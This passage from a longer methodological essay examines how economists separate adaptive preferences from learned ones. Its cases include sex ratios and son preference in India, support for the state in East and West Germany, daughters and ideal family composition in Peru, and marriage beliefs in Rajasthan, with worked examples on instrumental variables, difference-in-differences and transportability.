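People cannot opt out of some changes in circumstances, such as a shift in the local marriage market. *Sex ratio and fertility preferences in India* (Clément, Levasseur and Seetahul, 2025) examines whether women want fewer sons when their district has more men per woman. A wish for sons is plausibly a response to restricted options. A bride's parents often have to pay a dowry, custom discourages married daughters from supporting their parents, and in households that practise seclusion a mother may be able to go out only with a son. If women become scarce, families may compete for brides, and a daughter may become less of a burden.

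The data come from a national survey that asked married and previously married women, in 2004–05 and again in 2011–12, how many sons and daughters they would ideally have. In the first round, the averages were 1.40 sons and 1.09 daughters. Clément and colleagues matched these answers to district sex ratios from the 2001 and 2011 censuses. Their basic method, called fixed effects, compares the change in each woman's answers with the change in her district's sex ratio. This controls for lasting differences between women and for changes common to the whole country.

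This comparison has a problem of reverse causation. Where people strongly want sons, sex-selective abortion and the neglect of girls leave more men than women. Preference for sons therefore raises the sex ratio, and if a higher sex ratio in turn lowers that preference, the two effects partly hide each other. Clément and colleagues needed something that changes the sex ratio without otherwise changing what women want, and they chose temperature. They cite research suggesting that heat before conception leads to more male births, perhaps because it does more damage to sperm carrying an X chromosome, and that severe cold kills more male than female fetuses.

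The table gives the estimated effects of a 0.1 rise in the ratio of men to women aged 15 to 49, such as from 1.0 to 1.1, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. A 0.1 rise is large compared with the change across India between the two censuses, when the surplus of men fell only from 8% to 6%.

| Outcome | Fixed effects alone | With temperature as the instrument |
|---|---|---|
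| Ideal number of sons | −0.04 (−0.06 to −0.01) | −0.29 (−0.45 to −0.13) |
| Ideal number of daughters | +0.01 (−0.01 to +0.03) | +0.27 (+0.14 to +0.41) |
| Ideal number of children | −0.03 (−0.06 to +0.01) | −0.03 (−0.25 to +0.20) |

With the instrument, the effect on sons is almost eight times as large, and women appear to replace sons with daughters almost one for one. Clément and colleagues expected the ordinary estimate to be too small, so the change is in the direction they predicted, but its size is harder to accept. Women in the first round wanted 0.31 more sons than daughters. According to the instrumented estimates, a 0.1 rise in the sex ratio would reduce that gap by 0.56, and the average woman would then want more daughters than sons. That would be a remarkable reversal of a preference the study describes as deeply anchored in Indian society. A failure of the exclusion restriction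 could also produce an estimate this large.

Clément and colleagues largely assume that the restriction holds, treating climate as unrelated to women's fertility preferences. In their VoxDev summary, *Do skewed sex ratios reduce son preference?* (2026), they write that temperature-driven shifts in births are unrelated to later preferences "except through demographic composition". But the instruments are each district's average maximum and minimum temperatures over the decades when the adults in the census were born, not the temperatures on particular birth dates. Those decades are 1952–1986 for the 2001 census and 1962–1996 for the 2011 census, so the two periods share 25 of their 35 years. Fixed effects remove whatever stayed the same, so the estimate depends on how much warmer or cooler a district was in 1987–1996 than in 1952–1961.

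Districts that warmed faster may have differed in other ways by 2005–2012. Their harvests may have suffered, or their towns may have grown faster, and either could affect how useful a son seems. The regressions control for household income, farming, district deprivation and migration, which should account for part of these effects, but they cannot account for unmeasured changes in local attitudes.

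It is also unclear how temperature affects the sex ratio. The ratio was higher where average maximum temperatures were higher, as Clément and colleagues predicted, but lower where average minimum temperatures were higher. They attribute the second result to male fetuses dying in cold weather, but that would leave districts with milder winters with more men, the opposite of what they found. The instruments can strongly predict the sex ratio, as the study reports, without affecting it in the way the study describes.

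*Temperature and sex ratios at birth* (Abdel Ghany, Wilde and colleagues, 2026) linked about 5 million births in India and sub-Saharan Africa to daily temperatures during pregnancy. In both regions, days above 20 °C were associated with fewer male births. In sub-Saharan Africa, the decline followed heat early in pregnancy, as one would expect if heat stress causes more miscarriages of boys. In India, it followed heat in mid-pregnancy, when parents can learn the sex of the fetus, and was concentrated among older mothers and later births. Among mothers in northern states who had at least three children and no son, each extra day of 25–30 °C lowered the chance of a boy by 0.18 percentage points. Abdel Ghany and colleagues think that heat may prevent some sex-selective abortions of girls, possibly because families lose income and cannot afford them.

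If they are right, temperature affects the sex ratio partly through the wish for sons and through household income, and both could also be connected with what women say they want. Monotonicity would also be in doubt if heat leads to more boys in some districts and fewer in others. But the Indian evidence is fragile. Many of the estimates are not statistically significant, and the overall association in mid-pregnancy disappears in comparisons between births to the same mother. In addition, many of the adults in Clément and colleagues' study were born before India legalised abortion in 1971, so this mechanism could apply only to the younger ones.

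Clément and colleagues found similar fixed-effects results when they left out states that had limited family size. They also found that changes in the sex ratio were unrelated to women's height, which depends on conditions in early life. Neither check tests whether temperature affects preferences other than through the sex ratio. The study therefore gives moderate evidence that women want slightly fewer sons when women are scarce, and weak evidence that the effect is as large as the instrumented estimate.

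Even the smaller effect does not necessarily mean that a suppressed preference for daughters had emerged. As the sex ratio rose, dowries fell and women gained more say in household decisions, although Clément and colleagues did not use the instrument to estimate these changes. If daughters only became cheaper to marry off, Stigler and Becker would say that tastes had stayed the same. The design does avoid the problem of never-takers, because every woman in a district faces the same marriage market. But an influence that reaches everyone usually changes many things, which makes the exclusion restriction harder to believe.

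### From compliers to never-takers

In the job lottery, a researcher might try to reach the never-takers by improving the offer until some accept. Suppose the researcher offers another 1,000 women a job with free childcare.

| Offer | Hold a job | Want lifelong work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 32% |
| Job | 40% | 38% |
| Job with childcare | 60% | 46% |

The better offer brings in another 20% of women and raises the wish for lifelong work by another 8 points. If the assumptions hold, the effect on these women is 8/20, or 40 points, twice the effect on the original compliers. One explanation is that the more reluctant women had adapted more.

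With many offers of gradually increasing value, the researcher could divide the women into ever narrower bands. As the bands narrow, the average effect within each approaches the marginal treatment effect, which the economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil developed between 1999 and 2005. *Marginal treatment effects in the absence of instrumental variables* (2024) defines it as the expected effect of a treatment on people with given recorded characteristics and a given level of the unrecorded factors that determine whether they take it. If the women are lined up from least to most reluctant, with u running from 0 to 1, the marginal treatment effect is the average effect at each point on the line. The original compliers stand between u = 0.10 and u = 0.40. The complier estimate is the average of the marginal treatment effect over that stretch, and the population average is its average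 over the whole line. *A Computational Approach to Identification of Treatment Effects for Policy Evaluation* (2020) explains that many other quantities, including the effects of possible policies, are also weighted averages of the marginal treatment effect.

The data do not cover the last 40% of women, from u = 0.60 to u = 1, because no offer has reached them. If the effect rises in a straight line through the two estimates, 20 points in the middle of one band and 40 in the middle of the next, it averages 64 points among these women. If it levels off, it averages 40. If the most reluctant women are all settled, it is zero. All three curves fit the interviews equally well.

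Even the 40-point estimate is uncertain, because childcare changes the job as well as the number of women who accept it. Suppose the women who would have taken the plain job are 40% of the group, and childcare makes 5% of them want to keep working for life. That would explain 2 of the 8 points, and the effect on the newly recruited women would be 30 points rather than 40. Raising the wage or bringing the factory closer would cause similar problems. The most reluctant women might accept only a job so generous that it no longer resembles the option they lacked.

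Researchers can replace missing offers with assumptions. *A Computational Approach to Identification of Treatment Effects for Policy Evaluation* gives a method that works with an offer people either get or don't, and lets the analyst add many kinds of restrictions, including some on the shape of the curve. *Marginal treatment effects in the absence of instrumental variables* uses no instrument. It relies on any nonlinearity in how the probability of taking a treatment changes with people's characteristics, and assumes that this nonlinearity does not enter the outcome directly. An estimate of the effect on reluctant women would then depend on choosing the correct mathematical form for the influence of characteristics such as age and schooling, and there is seldom much evidence about that form.

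Weaker assumptions may not narrow the range of possible effects at all. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) considers a policy that would draw in a few more people, all of them never-takers under the existing instrument. Suppose a planned bus service would bring 1% of the women into the factory. If the researcher cannot rule out that at least 1% of the women are never-takers whom a job would turn towards lifelong work, and that at least another 1% are never-takers whom a job would turn against lifelong work, the average effect on the new workers could be anything from −100 to +100 points, even under monotonicity.

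To use the complier estimate for never-takers, a researcher has to assume the two groups are similar in some way. Angrist (2003), in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, set out a framework covering the possible assumptions of this kind when the instrument has two values, but describes attempts to get from the complier effect to the population average as "inherently speculative". A common choice is to assume that never-takers would respond like compliers of the same age and schooling. That may be reasonable when people decline for unrelated reasons, such as living too far from the factory. It is much less reasonable when some women decline because they have adapted, since the adaptation that keeps them out of the factory also determines how much working there would change what they want.

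## What can be learned by comparing populations that had different options?

A comparison of populations that lived under different regimes includes people who would have turned down any job offer, because they cannot decline a change of regime. After the Second World War, Germans in the Soviet occupation zone came to live under a Communist state that intervened heavily in the economy, while those in the western zones lived in a market economy. The two parts reunited under western institutions in 1990. If the two populations were alike before the division, we can use West Germans' preferences to infer what East Germans would have wanted under the western system.

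### Support for the state in East and West Germany

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln 2006, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007) uses Germany's division to test whether a political system changes what people want from the state. The data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families, the unemployed, the sick, the elderly and people who need care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for the state, and classified people by where they had lived before reunification.

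In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to support the state than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. By 2002, the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. If it kept shrinking at a constant rate, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

The gap was much larger among older people. It was between 3 and 11 points for those born after 1975, who had known Communism only as children and young teenagers, and between 21 and 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. Older West Germans tended to want less from the state than younger ones, while older East Germans tended to want more.

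Some of this could be adaptation to a lack of options. East Germans had few private alternatives to the state, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln suggest that people who are used to an all-encompassing state may come to think it necessary. But they also mention indoctrination through schools and television, which could change preferences even if no option were missing. West Germans also lacked the near-certain incomes that East German workers had, so we can't tell from the comparison whose preferences should be the standard.

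The East was also poorer, and people there gained more from redistribution between regions, which accounted for about a quarter of the gap. If Communism made the East poor, as Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln think possible, that quarter is part of Communism's total effect on preferences but not its direct effect, so whether to subtract it depends on which effect is being estimated.

The forecast of steady convergence now looks too optimistic. Interviewers asked the question again in 2017, 27 years after reunification, and East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did. Since 2002, the gap had narrowed significantly only for unemployment. The gap for illness was 9.8 points, and would take another 98 years to close at the pace of the previous 15 years. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap did not narrow significantly on any question after 2002, so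 most of the later convergence came from younger people replacing older ones.

Even among people born in the 1990s, those with a parent who had lived in East Germany were more likely to want the state to support families and older people. Being born in the eastern states made no detectable difference. For the village without jobs, this suggests that having jobs open from childhood may not be the fullest sense of restoring options, because a girl who grows up near a factory may still learn what to want from a mother who grew up without one.

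### Differences that came before Communism

The two populations may already have differed before Germany was divided. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, point out that American, British and Soviet representatives agreed on the border in September 1944, and that it followed the old boundaries of German states and provinces almost exactly, rather than simply marking where the armies stopped. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had found that pre-war incomes were similar on the two sides. Becker and colleagues looked at other characteristics, using data from 202 counties in the later East and 652 in the later West.

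| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Vote for the Communist Party, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |

The left's 15-point advantage in the East is about as large as the gap in support for the state more than 70 years later. Voting and answering a question about insurance are different measures, so the similar size may be a coincidence. But the vote shows that a gap of this size could have existed before anyone had lived under Communism. Comparing only places near the border doesn't remove the problem, because in the 59 counties that touched it, the blue-collar share was still 7.3 points higher on the eastern side.

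The war and the occupation then added new differences. Reparations cost the East 1,065 Reichsmarks per person and the West 23. By 1948, East German industry had 69% of the capital it had in 1936, while West German industry had more than it had in 1936. In 1946, there were 74 men for every 100 women in the Soviet zone and 79 to 84 in the western zones. A shortage of men might have drawn women into paid work under any political system.

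About 3.6 million people, or a fifth of the East's population, left for the West between 1945 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. In a 1971 survey, 61% of early migrants had more than basic schooling, compared with 39% of local West Germans. Later surveys found that people who had left before 1961 wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West. Those who most wanted what the West offered were probably the most likely to go there, so this is selection into opportunity on a national scale.

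Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that in 1945 half the people on each side favoured a large role for the state, and that everyone kept their views and passed them on to their children. Of every 100 people in the East, 20 leave. If 6 of those 20 favoured a large state, 44 of the 80 who stay do, so the departures alone raise support in the East by 5 points, to 55%. If none of the 20 favoured it, 50 of the 80 who stay do, and support rises by 12.5 points, to 62.5%. The leavers would also lower support in the West a little. Selection could plausibly explain part of a 15-point gap, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

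People also left for reasons other than politics. Christoph Eder and Martin Halla (2018), in *On the Origin and Composition of the German East-West Population Gap*, attribute most of that gap to a wave of migration three years before the East German state existed. They think these migrants left mainly to escape assault by the Soviet army. But skilled people were heavily over-represented among them, and better-educated people in Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's data want less from the state. The East could therefore have lost many opponents of a large state even if hardly anyone left because of their opinions.

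### What survives the criticism

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated part of this. If migration alone explained the gap and people's views were stable, individuals should not have changed their minds after reunification. They looked only at people who had answered in both 1997 and 2002, and found convergence about two-thirds as large as in the whole sample, so individuals had changed their minds. Becker and colleagues consider such convergence some of the more robust evidence, and say that communism "certainly" had an effect, although earlier studies may have exaggerated it.

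However, convergence after 1990 does not show how much of the gap Communism had created. Suppose that 10 of the 15 points dated from the 1920s and adaptation to Communism had added the other 5. If that adaptation wore off after reunification, the gap would shrink to 10 points and stay there. The gap would follow the same path if Communism had created all 15 points but 10 of them were too deeply rooted to change. The slowdown after 2002 is compatible with both accounts.

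The larger gap among older people is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It fits the idea that more years under Communism changed people more, but the people who decided to leave before 1961 were mostly adults, so their departure changed the make-up of the older generations most directly. Any regional differences from the 1920s would probably also be strongest among people who had grown up then or soon afterwards. As Becker and colleagues say, measuring exposure in years reduces some of the concerns about earlier differences and migration, but it doesn't remove them.

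Comparisons within East Germany avoid more of the difficulty. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Alexandra Avdeenko of the area beside the inner-German border, where the regime relocated whole villages and restricted people's movements even more than elsewhere. After reunification, the successor to the ruling party won a smaller share of the vote there than in the rest of the East. Communists had if anything done better there before the war, so older loyalties cannot explain the result. Another study they cite, by Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella, uses the birth-date cut-offs for starting school, which determined how many years of socialist schooling children had received by 1990. An extra year reduced the chance of getting a college degree. A degree is an outcome rather than a preference, but a researcher could use the same cut-offs to compare preferences.

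### Difference-in-differences and parallel trends

Women's employment in Germany raises a question similar to the one about the village. East German institutions encouraged women to take jobs, while West German ones deterred mothers from working full-time. According to research that Becker and colleagues review, East Germans held more egalitarian views about gender roles after reunification, and this gap showed no sign of closing. But women in the East were already more likely to work in 1925, before the country was divided.

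A researcher who has data from before the division can subtract the gap that already existed. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (East after − East before) − (West after − West before)

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the division the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both places. The two populations therefore do not have to start out alike. Becker and colleagues' figures on births outside marriage from 1937 and 2009 illustrate the calculation.

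| Births outside marriage | 1937 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.7% | 26.5% | +19.8 points |
| East | 10.0% | 58.1% | +48.1 points |

The gap in 2009 was 31.6 points. Subtracting the earlier gap of 3.3 gives an estimated effect of 28.3 points, assuming the share would otherwise have grown by the same number of points in both places. But it might have grown by the same *proportion* instead. The share roughly quadrupled in the West, and the same growth would have taken the East from 10% to about 40%, reducing the estimated effect to 18.5 points. The four figures fit both assumptions equally well, because nobody observed an undivided Germany in 2009.

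Researchers often check whether the two groups followed parallel trends in the years before the treatment. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else may still have affected only one group at the same time as the treatment. In Germany, the East's heavier reparations and greater shortage of men came at almost the same time as Communism, so comparing the 1920s with the 1930s could not have revealed their effects.

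The method also needs a measure of the outcome from before the change. Researchers have no panel data on who Germans in the 1920s thought should insure them against unemployment, so they have to rely on votes and jobs as indirect evidence. Someone studying the village would have the same problem, because employment records might show how many women in a nearby town worked before its factory opened, but probably not how many wanted to.

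### Following people who move

*The evolution of brand preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) studied why a brand of packaged goods can be popular in one place and unpopular in another. People in different places may face different prices and products, or they may have developed different tastes. Because moving changes people's surroundings but not their past, the study combined shoppers' purchases with their life histories to compare people who shopped under the same conditions but had previously lived in different places.

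Suppose a brand has 70% of the market in one region and 30% in another, and people who have just moved from the first region to the second choose it 46% of the time. Moving closes 24 points of the 40-point gap between the regions, because the shelves and prices are different. The other 16 points, or 40% of the gap, are preferences that the migrants brought with them. These figures are invented, but Bronnenberg and colleagues also attribute 40% of the geographic variation in market shares to brand preferences. They found that these preferences depend on past experience and are highly persistent, which gives established firms a lasting advantage over new ones. A new brand is in effect a restored option for people whose tastes formed without it, and these results suggest that many of them would keep buying the brands they know.

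This design assumes that people do not choose where to live because of the preference under study. The assumption is reasonable for grocery preferences, since few people would move to another region for its coffee, but much less so for political views or the wish to work.

About 7% of the East Germans in Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's sample had moved to the West. They still wanted more from the state than West Germans did, but the gap was at least twice as large for those who had stayed in the East. Living among West Germans may have changed the migrants' views, or people who already wanted less from the state may have been more likely to move. The movers were also younger, at 34 on average compared with 45. Their views did not change significantly between 1997 and 2002, which could mean they had finished adjusting or had never adjusted much. In the Tongan study, a lottery decided who could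 move, so the winners and losers had not sorted themselves this way.

A researcher would face the same selection problem when interviewing women who had left the village for a town with jobs. Interviewing the village's women before anyone moved would help, because the researcher could then subtract any existing difference in how often future migrants and their neighbours wanted jobs. The result would still describe only the women who leave.

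### When can one population stand in for another?

Most comparisons like these come with warnings about how the populations may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, try to state the conditions under which a comparison works. They define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from a population where researchers have done experiments to one where they can only observe. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", partly because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

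Their tool is the selection diagram, a single causal diagram for both populations, with arrows showing which variables affect which. The researcher adds a marker, S, pointing at every variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations or whose background distribution may differ. Leaving out a marker assumes that this part of the process is the same in both. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the effect can be transferred if and only if a set of algebraic rules, the do-calculus, can turn it into an expression where the markers appear only in terms that involve no intervention. In other words, the differences between the populations must affect only things that a researcher could learn by observing the new population.

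The village where 10 of 100 women now want paid work can be compared with a nearby town where every woman has had access to jobs since childhood. To avoid the selection problem with migrants, the town's figures cover only women born there, including those who have since left. Suppose 60% of the town's women with secondary schooling want paid work, compared with 30% of the rest. Since 70% of the town's women have secondary schooling, 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% of them want paid work overall. In the village, only 20% of women have secondary schooling.

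*The Do-Calculus Revisited* gives three examples of how two populations can differ, and each has a counterpart here.

| How the village and the town differ | What to use for the village | Share who would want paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling affects what women want, and fewer village women have it for reasons unrelated to jobs | The town's answers at each level of schooling, weighted by the village's schooling | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36% |
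| Encouraging parents are what matter, and they are equally common in both places, but the village has no secondary school | The town's overall share | 51% |
| Jobs lead girls to stay at school, perhaps more strongly in one place than in the other | The town's answers at each level of schooling, weighted by the schooling village girls would get if there were jobs | Anywhere from 30% to 60% |

The interviews are identical in all three rows. Adjusting for schooling is right if schooling itself affects what women want, but a mistake if schooling only reflects how encouraging their parents were. If schooling responds to jobs, the researcher needs to know how much schooling village girls would get with jobs available. None of them grew up with jobs available, so this is the positivity problem again, and the town's data cannot solve it.

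All three rows require the same assumption, that once jobs are open, women who are alike in whatever the researcher has identified as important, whether that is schooling or their parents' encouragement, will want paid work equally often in both places. In a selection diagram, this means that no marker points directly at the preference. Suppose that mothers-in-law in the village disapprove of working wives more than those in the town do. If this affects what women want and nobody has recorded it, the town's answers cannot be transferred to the village. Researchers who have recorded it in both places can compare women from similar families, as they did with schooling, provided that some families in the town are as disapproving as those in the village.

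Becker and colleagues' figures would justify marking class, religion and earlier politics as differences between East and West in a diagram of divided Germany. Researchers can reweight West Germans to match the East on class and religion, but they cannot adjust for the opinions of the people who left, because no survey recorded what Easterners wanted from the state before the departures began.

The 36% figure, where it applies, is a forecast for jobs that were open from childhood, and the town provides no evidence about jobs that open today. The forecast might be too high for the first girls to grow up after a factory opens in the village, because their mothers, unlike the town's, would not have had jobs to talk about. The evidence from Germans born in the 1990s suggests that a parent's past can influence what a child wants after the options have changed.

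## When preferences change after options return, is that adaptation undone or something learned?

Suppose a researcher has solved every problem described so far. A lottery decides which of many similar villages get a factory, and nobody moves away. Ten years later, 30% of women in the factory villages prefer paid work, compared with 10% in the others. The effect of ten years' access is therefore 20 percentage points, but this figure doesn't show why the women changed their minds.

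Suppose a woman now wants a factory job, but would have preferred to stay at home if the factory had not come. She may have given up on paid work because she couldn't have it, and begun to want it once she could, in which case her adaptation has been undone. Or she may never have known what factory work was like, and learned that she enjoys the company. A third possibility is that the factory made it too expensive for her to stay at home. Perhaps most households now have two wages, rents have risen, and hers can no longer manage on one, so she has come to think of housework as dull. That would be a new adaptation, this time to losing the option of staying at home.

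In all three cases Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, so even someone who could see both her potential outcomes could not tell which case was hers. On the broad causal definition, the woman who learned also had an adaptive preference, because she would have known about factory work if there had been a factory. Elster's fox differs from her because he runs down the grapes in response to being unable to reach them. If a woman only lacks information, a value learner could arrange for her to talk to factory workers in another town. If she has given up hope, that conversation might do nothing until a job is open to her.

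New options also tend to bring information. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) repeats Sen's example of a man who gladly accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the choice is tea or cocaine. He likes tea as much as before, but he has learned something about his host from the longer menu. Similarly, a woman who sees a factory open learns that some employers will hire women like her. It is almost impossible to give her the option without also giving her that knowledge.

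Researchers also cannot rely on her to explain why she changed her mind. Jacobs explains that people who pick up experience without noticing it may be unable to say whether they have new information or new preferences. Someone who likes to think of herself as consistent may also attribute a real change of preference to changed circumstances, and then look for facts to support that story.

### What happens if the factory closes?

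In *Sour grapes*, Elster proposes criteria for telling adaptive preferences from others. According to Mongin (1991), he separates reversible changes of preference from irreversible ones and counts learning as irreversible, which suggests a test. If a lack of jobs once suppressed a woman's wish to work, it should do so again when the jobs disappear, whereas a woman who has learned that she likes factory work should go on wanting it. The researcher would therefore interview the women again after the factory closes.

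This test assumes that adaptation reverses, which does not follow from Elster's classification. In Mongin's summary, whether a change is adaptive and whether it is reversible are separate questions, so an adaptation could in principle be permanent. Habit is another difficulty, because Elster counts it as irreversible too. Mongin gives the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside. He may be an informed man who has compared two ways of life, or something closer to an addict, and the two look the same from the outside. A former factory worker who still wants her job back could likewise have learned that it suits her, or she could just be used to it.

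Forgetting creates the opposite error. Suppose 20 women came to want factory work because they learned what it was like, and five years after the closure only eight still want it. The other 12 may have forgotten what they enjoyed about the work, but they look like women who have adapted again. They may also have learned something from the closure, such as that factory jobs don't last, in which case their preference for home would come from more information than before.

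Learning can also prevent an adaptation from coming back. If the fox had once eaten the grapes and found them sweet, he would have had trouble persuading himself that they were sour. A woman who had adapted to life without jobs might be unable to adapt again, because she now knows what she is missing. The test would classify her as having only learned, even though her earlier preference was adaptive in Elster's sense.

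Economists face a similar problem when people revise their own plans. Someone who orders fruit for next Friday and asks for chocolate when Friday comes may have given in to temptation or discovered that she is hungrier than she expected. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) conclude in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that studies which infer time inconsistency from such revisions need stronger assumptions than researchers may have appreciated. A reversal after the factory closes is still informative, particularly if it comes before the women have had time to forget much, but it is evidence of adaptation only to the extent that the researcher can rule out other explanations.

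### Daughters and sons in Peru

Shang, Jiang and Yin (2022), in *How Does Children's Sex Affect Parental Sex Preference*, tried to separate adaptation from learning without waiting for circumstances to reverse. They asked whether having a daughter changes how many sons and daughters a mother would ideally have. They studied mothers in Peru, where a first child's sex is close to random. Abortion has been illegal there since 1924, the ratio of male to female births has stayed near its natural level, and the general preference for daughters is very slight.

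The data come from a national survey run in 1996, in 2000 and from 2004 to 2011. Interviewers asked women to imagine going back to the time before they had children and to say how many children they would choose to have, how many of these should be boys, how many should be girls, and how many could be either. After excluding mothers of twins and women with more than ten births, Shang and colleagues had 108,036 mothers aged 15 to 49. On average, these women wanted 37.1% of their children to be boys and 38.5% to be girls, and had no preference for the other 24.4%.

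| Comparison | Ideal share of sons | Ideal share of daughters |
|---|---|---|
| First child a daughter rather than a son | −6.2 points | +5.3 points |
| The same, among mothers of one child | −9.2 | +8.5 |
| The same, among mothers of two or more | −5.1 | +4.1 |
| Two daughters rather than two sons | −8.9 | +6.3 |
| Daughter then son, rather than two sons | −5.4 | +3.1 |
| Son then daughter, rather than two sons | −4.2 | +1.2 |

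A first-born daughter lowers the share of sons that mothers consider ideal by about a sixth of its average. This overall effect is convincing because the first child's sex was nearly random. Some of it may be loyalty, since a mother might feel that saying she would have wanted only boys means wishing she hadn't had her daughter, but something about having a daughter clearly changes the answers.

Shang and colleagues conclude that both adaptation and learning contribute to the effect. In their theory of adaptation, parents move their ideal towards the mix of sons and daughters they actually have. A first child is half of a family of two but only a quarter of a family of four, so the child's sex should matter more in smaller families, and it did. Adaptation also implies that birth order should make no difference once the numbers of boys and girls are the same. In their theory of learning, birth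 order can matter, because parents may pay different amounts of attention to each child and may learn most from the first. A daughter did have a larger effect if she came first, by 1.3 points for the ideal share of sons and 2.0 points for the ideal share of daughters, and both differences were highly significant.

This conclusion depends on their particular theories, because learning alone could also make the effect larger among mothers of one child. Suppose nobody adapts. A mother learns what daughters are like from her first daughter and what sons are like from her first son, and both pleasantly surprise her. Raising her first daughter adds 4 points to her ideal share of daughters, and raising her first son takes 4 points away. Later children of the same sex teach her nothing new.

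| Family | If the first child is a girl | If the first child is a boy | Effect of a first-born daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | +4 | −4 | 8 points |
| Two children | +4 or 0, average +2 | 0 or −4, average −2 | 4 points |

The effect halves because half the mothers who have a second child learn about the other sex. The survey figures were 8.5 and 4.1 points. The 4 points in the example were chosen to fit the first figure, and the close match to the second is partly luck, because many of the mothers surveyed had three or more children, for whom this model predicts an even smaller effect. Still, the pattern that Shang and colleagues attribute to adaptation can appear without any adaptation.

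Fixed preferences could also produce some of the pattern. Suppose 1,000 mothers have a girl first and 1,000 have a boy first, and half of each group prefer sons and half prefer daughters. If the first child is not the sex they prefer, 80% have a second child, and if it is, 60% do. Then 700 in each group have a second child, so the first child's sex appears not to influence the decision. But among the mothers who stop at one, 67% of those with a girl prefer daughters, compared with 33% of those with a boy. Among those who have a second child, the difference is reversed, with 43% of those who had a girl first preferring daughters, compared with 57% of those who had a boy first. If the first child's sex also had a real effect of any kind on preferences, this selection would make the effect look larger among mothers of one child and smaller among the rest.

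Shang and colleagues were aware of this kind of selection but set it aside because the chance of a second birth did not depend on the first child's sex (p = 0.78). The example shows, however, that equal averages don't rule out selection. Some parents evidently do respond to their children's sexes, since parents were 2.8 percentage points more likely to have a third child if the first two were the same sex.

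The birth-order result is harder to explain by selection, because selection in this example would make the effect of a first-born daughter look smaller among mothers of two or more children. Adaptation could explain it, though. A mother whose first child is a girl spends some years with only a daughter. If she adapts to that, and adapts back slowly after her son is born, she will end up keener on daughters than a mother who had the same two children in the opposite order. Shang and colleagues exclude this explanation by assuming that parents adapt only to the final mix of sons and daughters.

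It is also unclear how closely the Peruvian case resembles a lack of options. Mongin criticises Elster for being slow to distinguish preferences that depend on a person's situation from preferences that depend on what she can get. The fox responds to grapes he can't reach, but a young mother with a daughter may still have a son. Women aged 40 and over are closest to the fox's position, since most of them will have no more children. If giving up on the unattainable were the main cause, we might expect the effect to be largest among them, but it was smaller. Among these women, a first-born daughter lowered the ideal share of sons by 5.0 points and raised the ideal share of daughters by 3.6 points. Among younger women, the changes were 6.7 and 6.0 points. Older women probably have more children, which could account for some of this difference, so the comparison is only weak evidence against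 the fox's kind of adaptation, and the study is better evidence that people come to favour what they have.

### Marriage offers in Rajasthan

A person's choices also depend on what she expects to happen, and a lack of options can change her expectations without changing her preferences. Andrew and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education*, separate preferences from expectations by controlling how much people know about the future. They surveyed 4,500 caregivers of adolescent girls in a rural district of Rajasthan, India, where parents usually decide how long a daughter stays in school and whom she marries.

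Some of the questions asked respondents to choose between complete futures, each specifying the daughter's education, her age at marriage and what her husband was like. Since nothing was left to chance, these choices depended on preferences alone. Other questions described a marriage offer that the parents had to accept or refuse, perhaps while the daughter was still at school, without knowing what offers would come later, so these choices depended on beliefs as well. Andrew and Adams-Prassl prove that the two sets of choices together identify both the preferences and the beliefs, given their model of how parents decide. Respondents did not have to state probabilities, which is an advantage when people are not used to thinking in percentages.

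Suppose a couple sends their daughter to college. A value learner watching them would infer that they value college for her. According to the survey, parents in this district would rather their daughters didn't go to college if they would marry the same man either way. But the parents believe college greatly improves a daughter's chances of a good match. They put the probability that a 19-year-old gets an offer from a high-quality groom at 26% if she has a degree, 12% if she finished high school, and less than 1% if she has only primary schooling.

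Early marriage has a similar explanation. Parents prefer to wait until a daughter is 18, the legal minimum, and are indifferent to waiting longer. They also believe her prospects get worse each year after she leaves school, so they may accept an earlier offer than they would like. An observer could mistake this choice for a preference for early marriage, or for an adaptation to a society where girls marry young. If the estimates are right, a change in parents' expectations could delay some marriages even if their preferences stayed the same.

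The same method would be useful in the village without jobs. An interviewer could describe a specific job to a woman, including the wage, the hours, who would look after her children and how her mother-in-law would react, rather than just ask whether she wants paid work. If she then chooses the job, she had been turning down a worse one that she had imagined. If she still chooses home, her preference may be settled or adapted, and the interviewer can't tell which from her answer.

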